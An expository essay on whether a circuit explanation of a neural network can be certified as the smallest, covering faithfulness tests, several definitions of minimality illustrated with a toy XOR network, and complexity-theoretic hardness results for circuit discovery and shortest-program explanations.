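# Certifying that an explanation of a learned model is the most parsimonious one

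## Circuits, faithfulness and four meanings of "smallest"

A neural network is a function made up of a very large number of simple numerical operations. Training adjusts the constants in those operations, called weights, until the outputs are good enough, and nobody decides what each part of the network will do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out afterwards which internal parts produce a given behaviour, and how. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) ties this work to practical goals, such as predicting how a model will act in new situations and monitoring it for signs of dangerous reasoning.

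Researchers usually produce an explanation far smaller than the network, either a short list of its parts or a short algorithm, and often describe it as minimal, optimal or complete. Calling an explanation the smallest implies that every smaller candidate fails, including those nobody has examined. Researchers use the same few words for several different claims, and whether anyone can check such a claim depends on which one is meant.

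### Networks as graphs, circuits as subsets

To make such claims precise, researchers represent the network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry one component's output to another. Researchers choose how finely to divide the network. A component may be a single neuron, which computes one number; an attention head, the part of a language model that moves information from one word position to another; or a convolutional filter, which scans an image for one local pattern. A circuit is a subset of these components, or of the connections between them, that someone proposes as the part that produces a behaviour.

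A much-studied example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that one name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from that name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The explanation consists of this circuit and a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other.

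A circuit cannot run by itself, because its components take inputs from components outside it. To test it alone, a researcher must choose the values those outside components supply. Replacing their activations (the numbers they compute on a given input) with something uninformative is called ablation. The simplest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, and they suggest this is because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, to preserve the sentence's grammar but remove the information about which name was repeated. A third option is patching, which inserts the values that the same components take on a different input. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) gives each removed connection the value it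 has on a prompt with the same form but a different correct answer.

### The faithfulness test

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour under ablation, to a stated tolerance, on a stated set of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) combines these choices into one faithfulness test, Φ. Given a circuit C inside a network G, Φ(C, G) is true if C counts as faithful and false otherwise. Every statement about minimality is relative to some Φ, which depends on the ablation rule, the set of inputs and the tolerance.

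The choice of tolerance can decide whether a circuit counts as faithful. Wang and colleagues measured performance by how much the model's score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one. The average gap was 3.56 for the full model, and the 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of that, about 87% of the full performance. The circuit is therefore faithful at a tolerance of 15% but not at 10%. Senthil Kumar accepts a circuit if its accuracy is at most five percentage points below that of the full network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, set a fixed target for the circuit's own prediction error instead of comparing it directly with the full model. In their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. A strict test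 would reject many published circuits, and a lax one would accept circuits much smaller than the published ones.

### Why researchers want small explanations

The simplest reason to want small circuits is that people can read them. Gao and colleagues trained language models in which most weights are zero, then pruned them separately for each of several simple tasks. The circuit for closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. Another circuit, for closing nested lists, has 7 nodes and 4 edges. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Longer text dilutes the average, so the researchers predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists. It did, both with and without pruning.

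Small circuits are also easier to test. A computer can try all 8,192 subsets of a 13-edge circuit, but not all 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets of a 400-edge circuit. Senthil Kumar concludes that a circuit's size determines which questions a researcher can ask about it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, add that a circuit with no superfluous parts is useful for control, because disabling any one of its neurons breaks what the circuit does.

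Gao and colleagues call size "only a proxy for interpretability", and interpreting each circuit by hand took roughly a day of a researcher's time. A circuit is also smallest only in a given unit, such as heads, edges or weights. A circuit of two heads may contain thousands of weights, and a circuit of 26 heads cannot be ranked against one of 400 edges. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may stretch across layers, so none of the obvious units is natural.

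### What "minimal", "optimal" and "complete" assert

Many authors include minimality in their description of circuit discovery. Barez and colleagues describe one main line of circuit research as a search for "minimal sets" of components that suffice for a behaviour, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines circuit discovery as identifying a "minimal subset" of the network's graph. The evidence usually supports a weaker claim. Gao and colleagues write that they prune to obtain "the smallest circuit which achieves a target loss", but they add in a footnote that the pruning leaves behind a few nodes with negligible effect, so the resulting circuit is probably not the smallest one.

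"Optimal" usually means smallest, and Adolfi and colleagues use it that way. *MINAR* (2026) has a different basis for the word. It studies a network trained to imitate the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. From a graph of 18,240 edges, the method recovered a circuit of 10 parameters, which an earlier theoretical analysis had predicted would be optimal. Experiments show that the circuit alone matches the full model's accuracy and that the model collapses without it. Neither experiment compares the circuit with other circuits, so any support for "optimal" must come from the earlier theory.

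An explanation is complete if it includes everything in the model that contributes to the behaviour, which can conflict with making it as small as possible. Wang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a model that runs two identical chains of components in parallel and succeeds if either chain does. One chain is enough for faithfulness, and if every link in it is needed, no smaller circuit is faithful. But the model uses both chains, so an explanation that names only one of them is incomplete. No circuit for this model can therefore be both the smallest and complete. GPT-2 small has similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, performance dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over.

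Their own criterion of minimality allows for such backups. It requires that for every component in the circuit there is some set of other components whose removal makes this component matter. The two parallel chains together meet this criterion, because removing one chain makes each link of the other essential. Under the definitions of Hadad and colleagues, the same pair of chains does not reach even the weakest grade of minimality, since no single removal breaks it. The same circuit can therefore be minimal under one paper's definition and not under another's.

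### Four kinds of minimality

Hadad and colleagues separate four claims, and a toy network of theirs shows that the four really differ. The network takes two bits, x₁ and x₂. Its six components compute

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = 0

where ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The output is the XOR of all six. Any bit XORed with itself gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the network computes x₂. Ablation here simply drops a component from the sum, which is the same as setting it to zero. The faithfulness test is as strict as it can be: the circuit must output x₂ on all four possible inputs.

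A circuit is **quasi-minimal** if it is faithful and contains at least one known component whose removal breaks faithfulness. Adolfi and colleagues introduced the notion for circuits. The whole network is quasi-minimal, because removing v₁ makes it output 0 for every input. It does not meet any stronger definition of minimality, because removing v₆ has no effect. A quasi-minimal circuit may therefore contain any number of unnecessary components.

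If every component is a breaking point of this kind, the circuit is **locally minimal**. An example is {v₁, v₂, v₃}, which computes x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ = x₂. Removing v₁ changes the output to 0, and removing only v₂ or only v₃ changes it to x₁ ⊕ x₂, so a researcher who tries removals one at a time will find nothing to remove. But v₂ and v₃ only cancel each other, and removing both leaves v₁, which is faithful by itself.

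A stronger claim, that the circuit is **subset-minimal**, closes this gap. A circuit is subset-minimal if it is faithful and removing any non-empty set of its components breaks faithfulness. The pair {v₂, v₄} computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Removing v₂ leaves v₄, which gives x₁ ⊕ x₂. Removing v₄ leaves v₂, which gives x₁, and removing both gives 0. All three results are wrong, so the pair is subset-minimal.

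Even so, {v₂, v₄} has two components, and {v₁} is also faithful with only one. A circuit is the **smallest** if it is faithful and no faithful circuit in the network has fewer components. Hadad and colleagues call this "cardinally minimal", and other authors say "minimum". The circuit {v₁} meets the definition because the only smaller circuit is the empty one, which outputs 0 and so is not faithful. Removing components from {v₂, v₄} cannot produce {v₁}, since the two circuits have no component in common.

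Each claim implies the weaker ones, and the network is small enough to count the circuits that satisfy each claim. Of its 64 possible circuits, 16 are faithful. All 16 are quasi-minimal, so showing that a circuit is quasi-minimal excludes no faithful circuit in this network. Of the 16, 8 are locally minimal, 5 are subset-minimal, and one is the smallest.

Two features of the example matter for real networks. First, adding a component can make a faithful circuit unfaithful; for example, {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not. Under a monotone test, where adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, every locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal, which rules out cases like {v₁, v₂, v₃}. Second, the result depends on the ablation value. If removed components are set to 1 instead of 0, keeping only v₁ leaves five ones in the sum, which flip the output, so {v₁} is no longer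 faithful. No other single component is faithful either, and the smallest faithful circuits have two members, such as {v₂, v₄}. Setting v₆ to 1 is open to the objection that v₆ never takes that value in normal operation, but the same objection applies to setting components to 0 in many real networks.

Senthil Kumar slightly retrains language models so that a behaviour concentrates in fewer connections. For 19 of the resulting circuits, it was possible to test every subset. Eleven were "exactly minimal", or subset-minimal in the terms above, and the other eight contained removable edges. The search does not establish whether any of the eleven is the smallest, because it covered only subsets of each circuit and not the rest of the network.

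### Local and global claims

A faithfulness test also covers a range of inputs. Adolfi and colleagues call a claim local if it concerns a finite list of known inputs and global if it concerns every possible input. The toy network has only four inputs, so the global check takes four runs. If a researcher tested only the two inputs with x₁ = 0, {v₄} would look as good as {v₁}, because v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ equals x₂ there. Both circuits would be faithful on those inputs and have a single component, but {v₄} is wrong on the other two.

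Nearly all practical tests are local, because real input spaces are enormous. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. Hadad and colleagues make claims of intermediate scope, covering every point in a small neighbourhood around given inputs. When they used an ordinary test on sampled inputs to build circuits for a network that reads handwritten digits, only about 19% of the circuits stayed within tolerance throughout the surrounding neighbourhood. This suggests that a local test may be weak evidence even about nearby inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think the gap between local and global claims partly explains "interpretability illusions", where a circuit seems faithful on a dataset but misdescribes the model elsewhere.

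If the test requires agreement on each input, a circuit that is faithful on every input is also faithful on any list of inputs. A proof that no circuit with fewer than ten components is faithful on the list therefore rules out such circuits globally too. But if a nine-component circuit is faithful on the list, ten could still be the global minimum, because the smaller circuit may fail on an input outside the list.

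### Certificates and the form of the question

Suppose someone claims that a circuit of 40 components is the smallest faithful circuit for some behaviour on a list of inputs. A critic who has found a faithful circuit of 39 components can refute the claim by showing it. Anyone can check that circuit by running the faithfulness test once, without knowing how the critic found it or how long that took. Evidence like this is called a certificate because it lets a checker confirm a claim with far less work than finding the evidence took. The defender has nothing comparable to show. Producing the 40-component circuit proves that it is faithful, but not that every circuit with 39 or fewer components is unfaithful.

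The table shows how quickly the number of circuits to test grows when a checker works by brute force. The example is a 13-edge circuit in GPT-2 small, whose graph has 2,041 edges in Senthil Kumar's version.

| Claim | Circuits to test | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | The circuit, and the circuit without one named edge | 2 |
| Locally minimal | The circuit, and the circuit without each edge in turn | 14 |
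| Subset-minimal | Every subset of the circuit | 8,192 |
| Smallest | The circuit, and every circuit in the network with at most 12 edges | about 10³¹ |

Faster methods sometimes exist, and particular cases can be easy. In the toy network, proving that {v₁} is the smallest circuit requires checking only {v₁} and the empty circuit. Complexity theory studies whether a method can work efficiently for every network, including the hardest ones. It sorts questions by the form of a yes answer, and it counts a check as quick if its running time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or cube, rather than doubling with each added component.

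**NP** contains the questions where yes means "some object exists" and a checker can quickly verify the object. "Is there a faithful circuit with fewer than 40 components?" is in NP if the claim is local, because the checker only has to run the proposed circuit on the listed inputs. **coNP** contains the questions where yes means "every object satisfies the condition", such as "Is every circuit with fewer than 40 components unfaithful?" A no answer to a coNP question always has a certificate that can be checked quickly, in this case a faithful circuit with fewer than 40 components. Most complexity theorists believe that for some coNP questions, yes answers have no short certificates, though nobody has proved it. A claim of minimality is therefore easy to refute once someone has found a smaller faithful circuit, but a true claim may have no short proof.

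A globally faithful circuit agrees with the model on every input. The claim that a smaller one exists therefore has the form "some object exists such that for every other object a condition holds", which places it in the class **Σ₂ᵖ**. The claim that no smaller one exists belongs to **Π₂ᵖ**, whose questions have the form "for every object, some other object exists such that a condition holds". Here, for every smaller circuit, there must be some input on which it disagrees with the model. Showing the 39-component circuit is no longer enough to refute this claim, because someone still has to establish that the circuit agrees with the model on every input.

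A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class, a meaning unrelated to the completeness of an explanation. A hard problem may still be fixed-parameter tractable, which means it has a method whose running time grows steeply only with one quantity that may be small in practice, such as the size of the circuit. Testing every subset of a given circuit on a list of inputs is such a method, because the time doubles with each component of the circuit but grows only moderately with the size of the network. Searching the whole network for a smaller circuit by brute force is not, because the size of the network is raised to a power that rises with the size of the circuit. W[1]-hard problems are believed to have no fixed-parameter method, and Adolfi and colleagues found that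 several circuit questions are W[1]-hard.

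## How hard it is to check that a circuit is the smallest

A brute-force check of a 13-edge circuit in GPT-2 small would have to test about 10³¹ alternatives, but a problem with many alternatives can still be easy. For example, a planner who wants the cheapest set of roads connecting every town in a region has exponentially many options, but can always find the best one by repeatedly adding the cheapest road that does not close a loop. Adolfi and colleagues proved that no similar shortcut exists for circuits in one common kind of network, unless some widely held conjectures in complexity theory are false.

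The proofs concern multi-layer perceptrons, whose neurons form layers, each feeding only the next. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. The final neuron outputs only 0 or 1. A circuit includes all the connections between its neurons, and ablation sets the removed neurons to zero. The circuit must keep the input and output neurons and match the network's output exactly.

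The central question is whether, given a network, an input and a number u, the network contains a faithful circuit of at most u neurons. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this question is NP-complete. To show that it is hard, they used a reduction, which is a procedure for translating any instance of a known hard problem into a circuit question with the same answer. A fast method for answering the circuit question would therefore also solve the known hard problem quickly.

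### A friendship puzzle inside a network

The hard problem in this case is called clique. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates it in a blog post, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

The reduction takes a set of people, their friendships and a group size k, and builds a four-layer network. The output neuron's threshold is k(k − 1)/2, the number of pairs in a group of k people.

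| Layer | Neurons | When a neuron is active |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One | The input is 1 |
| People | One per person | The input neuron is active |
| Friendships | One per friendship | The neurons of both friends are active |
| Output | One | At least k(k − 1)/2 friendship neurons are active |

If there are enough friendships to reach the threshold, an input of 1 activates every neuron in the full network and the output is 1. A faithful circuit must also output 1, so it needs at least k(k − 1)/2 friendship neurons and the neurons of both people in each friendship. It uses the fewest neurons when these friendships are among as few people as possible. Fewer than k people cannot have that many friendships, and k people have that many only if they are all friends with each other. A faithful circuit with k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons, including the input and output neurons, therefore exists exactly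 when the graph contains k mutual friends.

Suppose there are five people and k = 3. If the friendships are A–B, B–C, A–C, C–D and D–E, the network has 12 neurons and the smallest faithful circuit has 8: the neurons for A, B and C, their three friendships, the input and the output. If the friendships are instead A–B, B–C, C–D, D–A and D–E, no three people are mutual friends. Any three friendships then involve at least four people, so the smallest faithful circuit has 9 neurons. Deciding between 8 and 9 therefore requires finding out whether any three people are mutual friends. This is easy with five people, but with all of Facebook and k = 300, one would have to find out whether 45,152 neurons are enough, and doing that quickly would solve the problem that Fortnow describes.

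The problem is hard even for a single input, and the choice of input hardly matters. It is hard because neurons depend on each other. A friendship neuron, for example, is useless unless the circuit also keeps the neurons of both friends. The road planner doesn't face this difficulty, because it is always safe to add the cheapest road that does not close a loop.

### When the circuit must work on every input

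The same network shows that the global question is also hard. The network has only two possible inputs, and on input 0 every circuit outputs 0, as the full network does. A circuit that is faithful on input 1 is therefore faithful on both.

But Adolfi and colleagues proved the stronger result that the global question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Their proof starts from a problem about lists of rules. Each rule states three conditions, such as "bit 1 is on, bit 4 is off and bit 7 is on", and every input satisfies at least one rule in the list. The problem is to decide whether k of the rules are enough to cover every input. The corresponding network has two neurons for each rule and outputs 1 whenever a rule applies, so it always outputs 1. The other neurons are wired so that removing any of them makes the output 0 on some input. A faithful circuit can therefore leave out neurons only by dropping rules,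 and the rules it keeps must still cover every input.

In the friendship network, running a proposed circuit once or twice is enough to prove that it works. In the rule network, the proof has to show that the remaining rules cover every input, and with 50 input bits there are about 10¹⁵ inputs.

Because the local question is in NP, a program can quickly translate it into satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Researchers have spent decades building SAT solvers, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using them for local circuit questions. No such quick translation exists for the global question unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are the same class.

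### Small circuits, near misses and counts

The circuit question stays W[1]-hard even if the network's depth, weights and biases and the circuit's size and width are all small at the same time. This follows from the friendship network, which has four layers, one input neuron, one output neuron and no weight larger than 1. Its largest bias and the circuit's size and width depend only on k, not on the number of people, and finding k mutual friends is W[1]-hard when k is the quantity held small.

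The exception is the total number of neurons. If it is small, as it is when the network's depth and width are both small, a computer can try every subset. This helps little in practice, since a network of 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets.

A researcher might also settle for a circuit that is nearly the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues report that no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. They also report that fast methods cannot guarantee a circuit within every percentage of the smallest size that a researcher might choose, such as 1% or 0.1%. Their proof of the second result does not rule out a fast method that always finds a circuit at most, for example, twice as large as necessary. That guarantee would be much weaker than a guarantee that the circuit is the smallest, but it would still be useful because it would set a lower bound on the size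 of every faithful circuit.

Adolfi and colleagues also rule out methods that are always fast and probably correct, methods that are always correct and probably fast, and methods that are always fast and wrong on only a small number of networks of each size. The last result is limited because the number of possible networks grows exponentially with their size, so a method could fail on a great many artificial networks and still succeed on every network that anyone trains.

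If faithful circuits of the right size were abundant, a crude search might find one by chance, so Adolfi and colleagues asked how hard it is to count them. In the friendship network, each group of k mutual friends corresponds to exactly one circuit of the target size, so counting the circuits means counting the groups. The count is #P-complete locally and #P-hard globally, where #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem. A fast method for a #P-complete problem would also solve every problem in NP, coNP, Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ, and as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), nobody knows whether one exists. A researcher therefore has no general way to tell in advance whether a search is likely to succeed.

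Adolfi and colleagues give the same classification for counting subset-minimal circuits. Their proof that the local count belongs to #P assumes a checker can quickly confirm that a circuit is subset-minimal. That is doubtful when components can cancel each other, as v₂ and v₃ do in the toy network. Their proof of hardness does not depend on this assumption.

### Checking a circuit that someone has already found

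These results concern whether a small circuit exists. A researcher who has published a circuit wants to know whether it is the smallest, and the two questions could differ in difficulty. For example, already having a faithful circuit of 40 neurons might make it easier to find out whether one of 39 exists.

Starting with a faithful circuit does not make it easy, in the worst case, to check that the circuit is the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues do not state this result, but it follows from their friendship network with one addition. The addition is a group of k + 1 newcomers who know nobody in the original group and have exactly k(k − 1)/2 friendships among themselves, arranged so that no k of them are all mutual friends. For k = 3, the newcomers can be four people in a chain of friendships, W–X–Y–Z. The newcomers' neurons, with the input and the output, form a faithful circuit that is exactly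 one neuron larger than a circuit built from k mutual friends. The claim that this circuit is the smallest is therefore true exactly when the original group contains no k mutual friends, so a fast method for checking such claims would solve the clique problem. Since the claim has the form "every smaller circuit is unfaithful", checking it is coNP-complete.

The proof for the global case similarly adds a second list of rules, which uses new input bits, covers every input and needs all of its k + 1 rules to do so. Such lists exist for any number of rules from eight up, and fewer than eight rules with three conditions each can never cover every input. Because the two lists use different bits, a set of rules from both lists covers every input only if its rules from one of the lists already do so alone. The circuit that keeps only the second list is then the smallest exactly when no k rules from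 the first list cover every input. Checking a global claim of this kind is therefore Π₂ᵖ-complete.

The table lists the classes. "Proved" marks results of Adolfi and colleagues, and "follows" marks results that need only a short further argument. "At most" marks an upper bound, meaning that the form of the claim places it in that class but it may be easier. "Open" marks a question that Adolfi and colleagues list as unsolved.

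| Question | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a faithful circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete (proved) | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (proved) |
| Is there a subset-minimal circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete (proved) | NP-hard and in Σ₂ᵖ (proved); Σ₂ᵖ-complete (follows) |
| How hard is it to find a subset-minimal circuit of any size? | Open | Open |
| Is this circuit faithful? | Quick to check | coNP-complete (follows) |
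| Is this circuit locally minimal? | Quick to check | At most one coNP question and one NP question |
| Is this circuit subset-minimal? | At most coNP | At most Π₂ᵖ |
| Is this circuit the smallest? | coNP-complete (follows) | Π₂ᵖ-complete (follows) |

The top two rows describe the same problem in different words. Anyone who has a faithful circuit of at most u neurons can keep removing neurons until no further removal is possible without breaking it, and the result is subset-minimal and no larger. The second global entry can therefore be sharpened to Σ₂ᵖ-complete. At least one subset-minimal circuit always exists, because the whole network is faithful and could in principle be shrunk to one. But a search that removes one neuron at a time can get stuck at a circuit that is only locally minimal, and nobody has shown whether a fast method can avoid this. A fast local method does exist for the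 weaker requirement of quasi-minimality.

Global faithfulness is already hard to confirm for a given circuit. To see why, one can build a network from a list of rules that may or may not cover every input, then add one neuron that always switches the output on. The full network always outputs 1, so the circuit without the extra neuron is faithful exactly when the rules cover every input. Deciding whether they do is a standard coNP-complete problem. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves a parallel result for decision systems, where confirming that even one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete. Global local minimality adds a requirement that is easier to check. Each component must have an input on which removing that component changes the output, and a checker can verify these inputs quickly once they are supplied.

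The local entry for the smallest circuit limits how short certificates can be. If every true local claim that a circuit is the smallest had a short proof that could be checked quickly, then so would every yes-instance of a coNP problem, and NP would equal coNP. A researcher can still have a short proof for a particular network, but no certificate format can be short for every network unless NP equals coNP.

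### The conjectures behind the results

All of these results depend on unproven conjectures. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, all the questions in the table have fast methods, including the global ones. The claim about certificates depends on the stronger conjecture that NP and coNP differ, and the gap between local and global questions depends on NP and Σ₂ᵖ being different.

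P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026. In a Computational Complexity post that day, the same one that describes the Facebook example, Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Ten days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that theorists have considered this result a "warmup" for P versus NP since the late 1970s. The proofs do not weaken the case for P ≠ NP.

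The W[1]-hardness results that Adolfi and colleagues published in 2025 are now less secure. They assume that W[1]-hard problems have no fixed-parameter methods. One of the main reasons to believe this was that it follows from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds, roughly, that SAT always needs exponential time in the worst case. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow mentions an algorithm that refutes this hypothesis. The refutation does not produce a fixed-parameter method for clique or for circuits, so the assumption may well still be true. The NP-completeness and Σ₂ᵖ-completeness results do not depend on the hypothesis.

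### Do the hard cases resemble trained networks?

The main objection to these worst-case results is that nobody trains a network to encode a friendship graph. The results show only that some networks are hard, and training may produce networks whose smallest circuits are easy to find and check. Experience with other NP-complete problems partly supports this objection. Fortnow observes in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that algorithms for problems such as SAT have improved so much that people rarely meet an instance they cannot solve unless they look for one.

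Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes the problem easier. One candidate is redundancy, because a heuristic search is more likely to find a circuit that produces a given behaviour if the network contains many of them. Part of their reply is that existing methods for finding circuits often disagree with each other, return unfaithful circuits, and vary widely in performance from task to task, as one would expect if the problem were hard in practice too. This is fairly weak evidence, because a crude method can fail on an easy problem and most of these methods do not attempt an exhaustive search.

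The other part of the reply is more convincing, at least for certification. Adolfi and colleagues argue that researchers know too little about trained networks to say which assumptions about them are safe, so it makes sense to ask first what can be guaranteed without any. If a helpful structure exists, someone has to describe it before anyone can design an algorithm whose guarantees rely on it. A researcher who only wants a good circuit doesn't need such a description, because a circuit found by luck is just as useful. But showing that no smaller circuit exists requires ruling out those the search did not visit, which a lucky search cannot do. Redundancy, for example, makes faithful circuits easier to find but gives no reason to think that the one found is the smallest.

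A narrower form of the objection is that the proofs cover perceptrons, while most interpretability research now concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models. Adolfi and colleagues answer that transformers contain perceptrons, so the results apply to finding circuits of neurons inside them. This seems right, since a method that worked for every transformer would have to work for those in which the perceptron layers do all the relevant computing. The answer does not automatically apply to circuits of attention heads, such as the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small. That model has only 144 heads, and a hardness result describes how the work grows with the size of the network, not how much work one fixed network takes. Still, 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so checking them all is infeasible even there.

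Two other simplifications matter less than they seem to. The proofs for faithful circuits use zero ablation, which many researchers avoid, but Adolfi and colleagues also studied patching. There the task is to find at most k neurons whose activations from one input, when patched into the network's runs on a list of other inputs, make it produce the first input's output every time. The local version of this problem is also NP-complete, and it is hard to approximate in the same ways. The proofs also require an exact match, whereas researchers usually allow published circuits some error. But the output in the friendship network is always 0 or 1, so a circuit is either exactly right or off by 1. On a single input, any tolerance below 1 is therefore equivalent to requiring an exact match, and the problem is just as hard.

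## When the explanation may be any program or any Boolean circuit

The circuits compared so far are all parts of a network. But researchers also explain behaviour with algorithms, such as the three steps by which GPT-2 small finds the right name, and an algorithm need not resemble any part of the network. If a network adds two numbers with a huge lookup table, its smallest faithful circuit may be huge too, while a program that adds the numbers takes one line. Showing that an explanation is the shortest of any kind therefore requires comparing it with every possible program.

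The Kolmogorov complexity of a behaviour is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, writes it as

K(g) = min { |p| : U(p, x) = g(x) for every input x }

where g is the function from inputs to outputs, U is a fixed programming language, p is a program in that language and |p| is its length in bits.

The shortest program need not describe how the network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, require a mechanistic explanation to refer to real entities inside the model and to trace a chain of causes from them to the behaviour. The one-line addition program does neither for the lookup table. Kolmogorov complexity is still relevant to mechanistic explanations, because any explanation detailed enough to reproduce the behaviour can be turned into a program. A proof that no program shorter than 10,000 bits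 reproduces a behaviour would also show that no shorter explanation of any form reproduces it.

### No general method finds the shortest program

On a finite list of inputs, a behaviour is a table of outputs. Running every shorter program cannot, in general, confirm that a given program is the shortest one that produces the table, because some programs never stop, and no general method can distinguish a program that will never stop from one that needs more time. Someone who runs all the shorter programs in parallel will eventually have the shortest one that produces the table, but in general will not know that the search is over.

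No cleverer method can succeed either. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every finite table. A second program could then go through all finite tables in order, measure each one with the first program, and print the first table whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Such a table exists, because there are infinitely many tables and only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. But the second program consists of the first program, a simple loop and the number one million, which together might take 11,000 bits. It would print a table that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

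Gregory Chaitin used a similar argument to show that mathematical proof does not help much either. His argument applies to any formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules that lets a computer check proofs, as long as the system proves no false statements about program length. A program can list the system's proofs in order until it finds one that some particular table has a complexity above a million bits, and then print that table. Suppose this program takes 20,000 bits, including the axioms and rules. If it found such a proof, the proved statement would be false, because a 20,000-bit program would have printed the table. The system therefore contains no such proof, even though the statement is true of all but finitely many tables.

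The same reasoning works for any threshold slightly above the length of the searching program. Proving that a program of b bits is the shortest for its table means proving that the table needs at least b bits, so b cannot be much more than 20,000 in this example. Only finitely many programs are that short, so the system can prove only finitely many programs to be the shortest for their tables. Adding axioms raises the limit, but it also makes the system longer, and the longer system still has a limit.

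Chaitin's theorem does not rule out a proof that a very short program is the shortest one that produces its output. Such a proof must show that every shorter program either prints something else or never stops. That may be manageable for a 20-bit program in a simple language, since only about a million programs are shorter.

If the behaviour covers infinitely many inputs, such as texts of any length, it can be impossible even to refute a claim that an explanation is the shortest. A critic would have to show that a shorter program is faithful, but by Rice's theorem no general method can determine what an arbitrary program computes. Fortnow discusses the theorem in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025).

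### What finite tables and time limits change

The arguments above already concern finite tables, so a finite list of inputs does not by itself make the shortest program computable. A time limit is also needed because some programs never stop. A computer can then run each shorter program for the permitted time and compare its output with the table. For programs of up to 100 bits, this takes about 10³⁰ runs, so the question is decidable in principle but brute force is impractical.

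A time limit can also change which program is shortest. The shortest program that finishes within a million steps may be longer than one that needs a billion steps, so a claim that a program is the shortest has to include the limit.

Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, survey the time-limited problem, MINKT, which is to decide whether some program of at most s bits produces a given string within t steps. The problem is in NP if t is not too large compared with the rest of the input, because a checker can run a proposed program. The claim that no such program exists is therefore in coNP, like a local claim that a circuit is the smallest in its network. Nobody has shown that MINKT is NP-complete.

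There is still good reason to think MINKT is hard. Suppose someone fills a table of a million bits with the output of an encryption method that uses a secret 128-bit key. A 5,000-bit program containing the method and the key might reproduce the table quickly. A truly random table almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits. A fast algorithm for MINKT would distinguish the two tables, which good encryption is designed to make infeasible. Certifying that a table has no short program is therefore at least as hard as recognising that it did not come from such an encryption method.

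### Smallest formulas

If the candidates are restricted to formulas or Boolean circuits, no time limit is needed, because evaluating either always finishes. A Boolean formula combines true-or-false inputs with AND, OR and NOT. *Explainability via Short Formulas* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2022) treats the smallest formula equivalent to a given one as its best global explanation. For example, the best global explanation of ¬¬¬¬¬¬p is p.

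Deciding whether a formula has an equivalent of at most k symbols is in Σ₂ᵖ, because the question is whether some formula of that size agrees with the original on every input. The problem is also coNP-hard. A formula that is never true is equivalent to the constant "false", so a fast method for finding smallest equivalents would also quickly determine whether a given formula can ever be true.

Jaakkola and colleagues also study explanations of a single output. If a formula is true on some input, its explanation must also be true on that input, and the formula must be true wherever the explanation is. For example, when all three variables are true, the smallest explanation for (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ is x₃, because x₃ alone guarantees that the formula is true.

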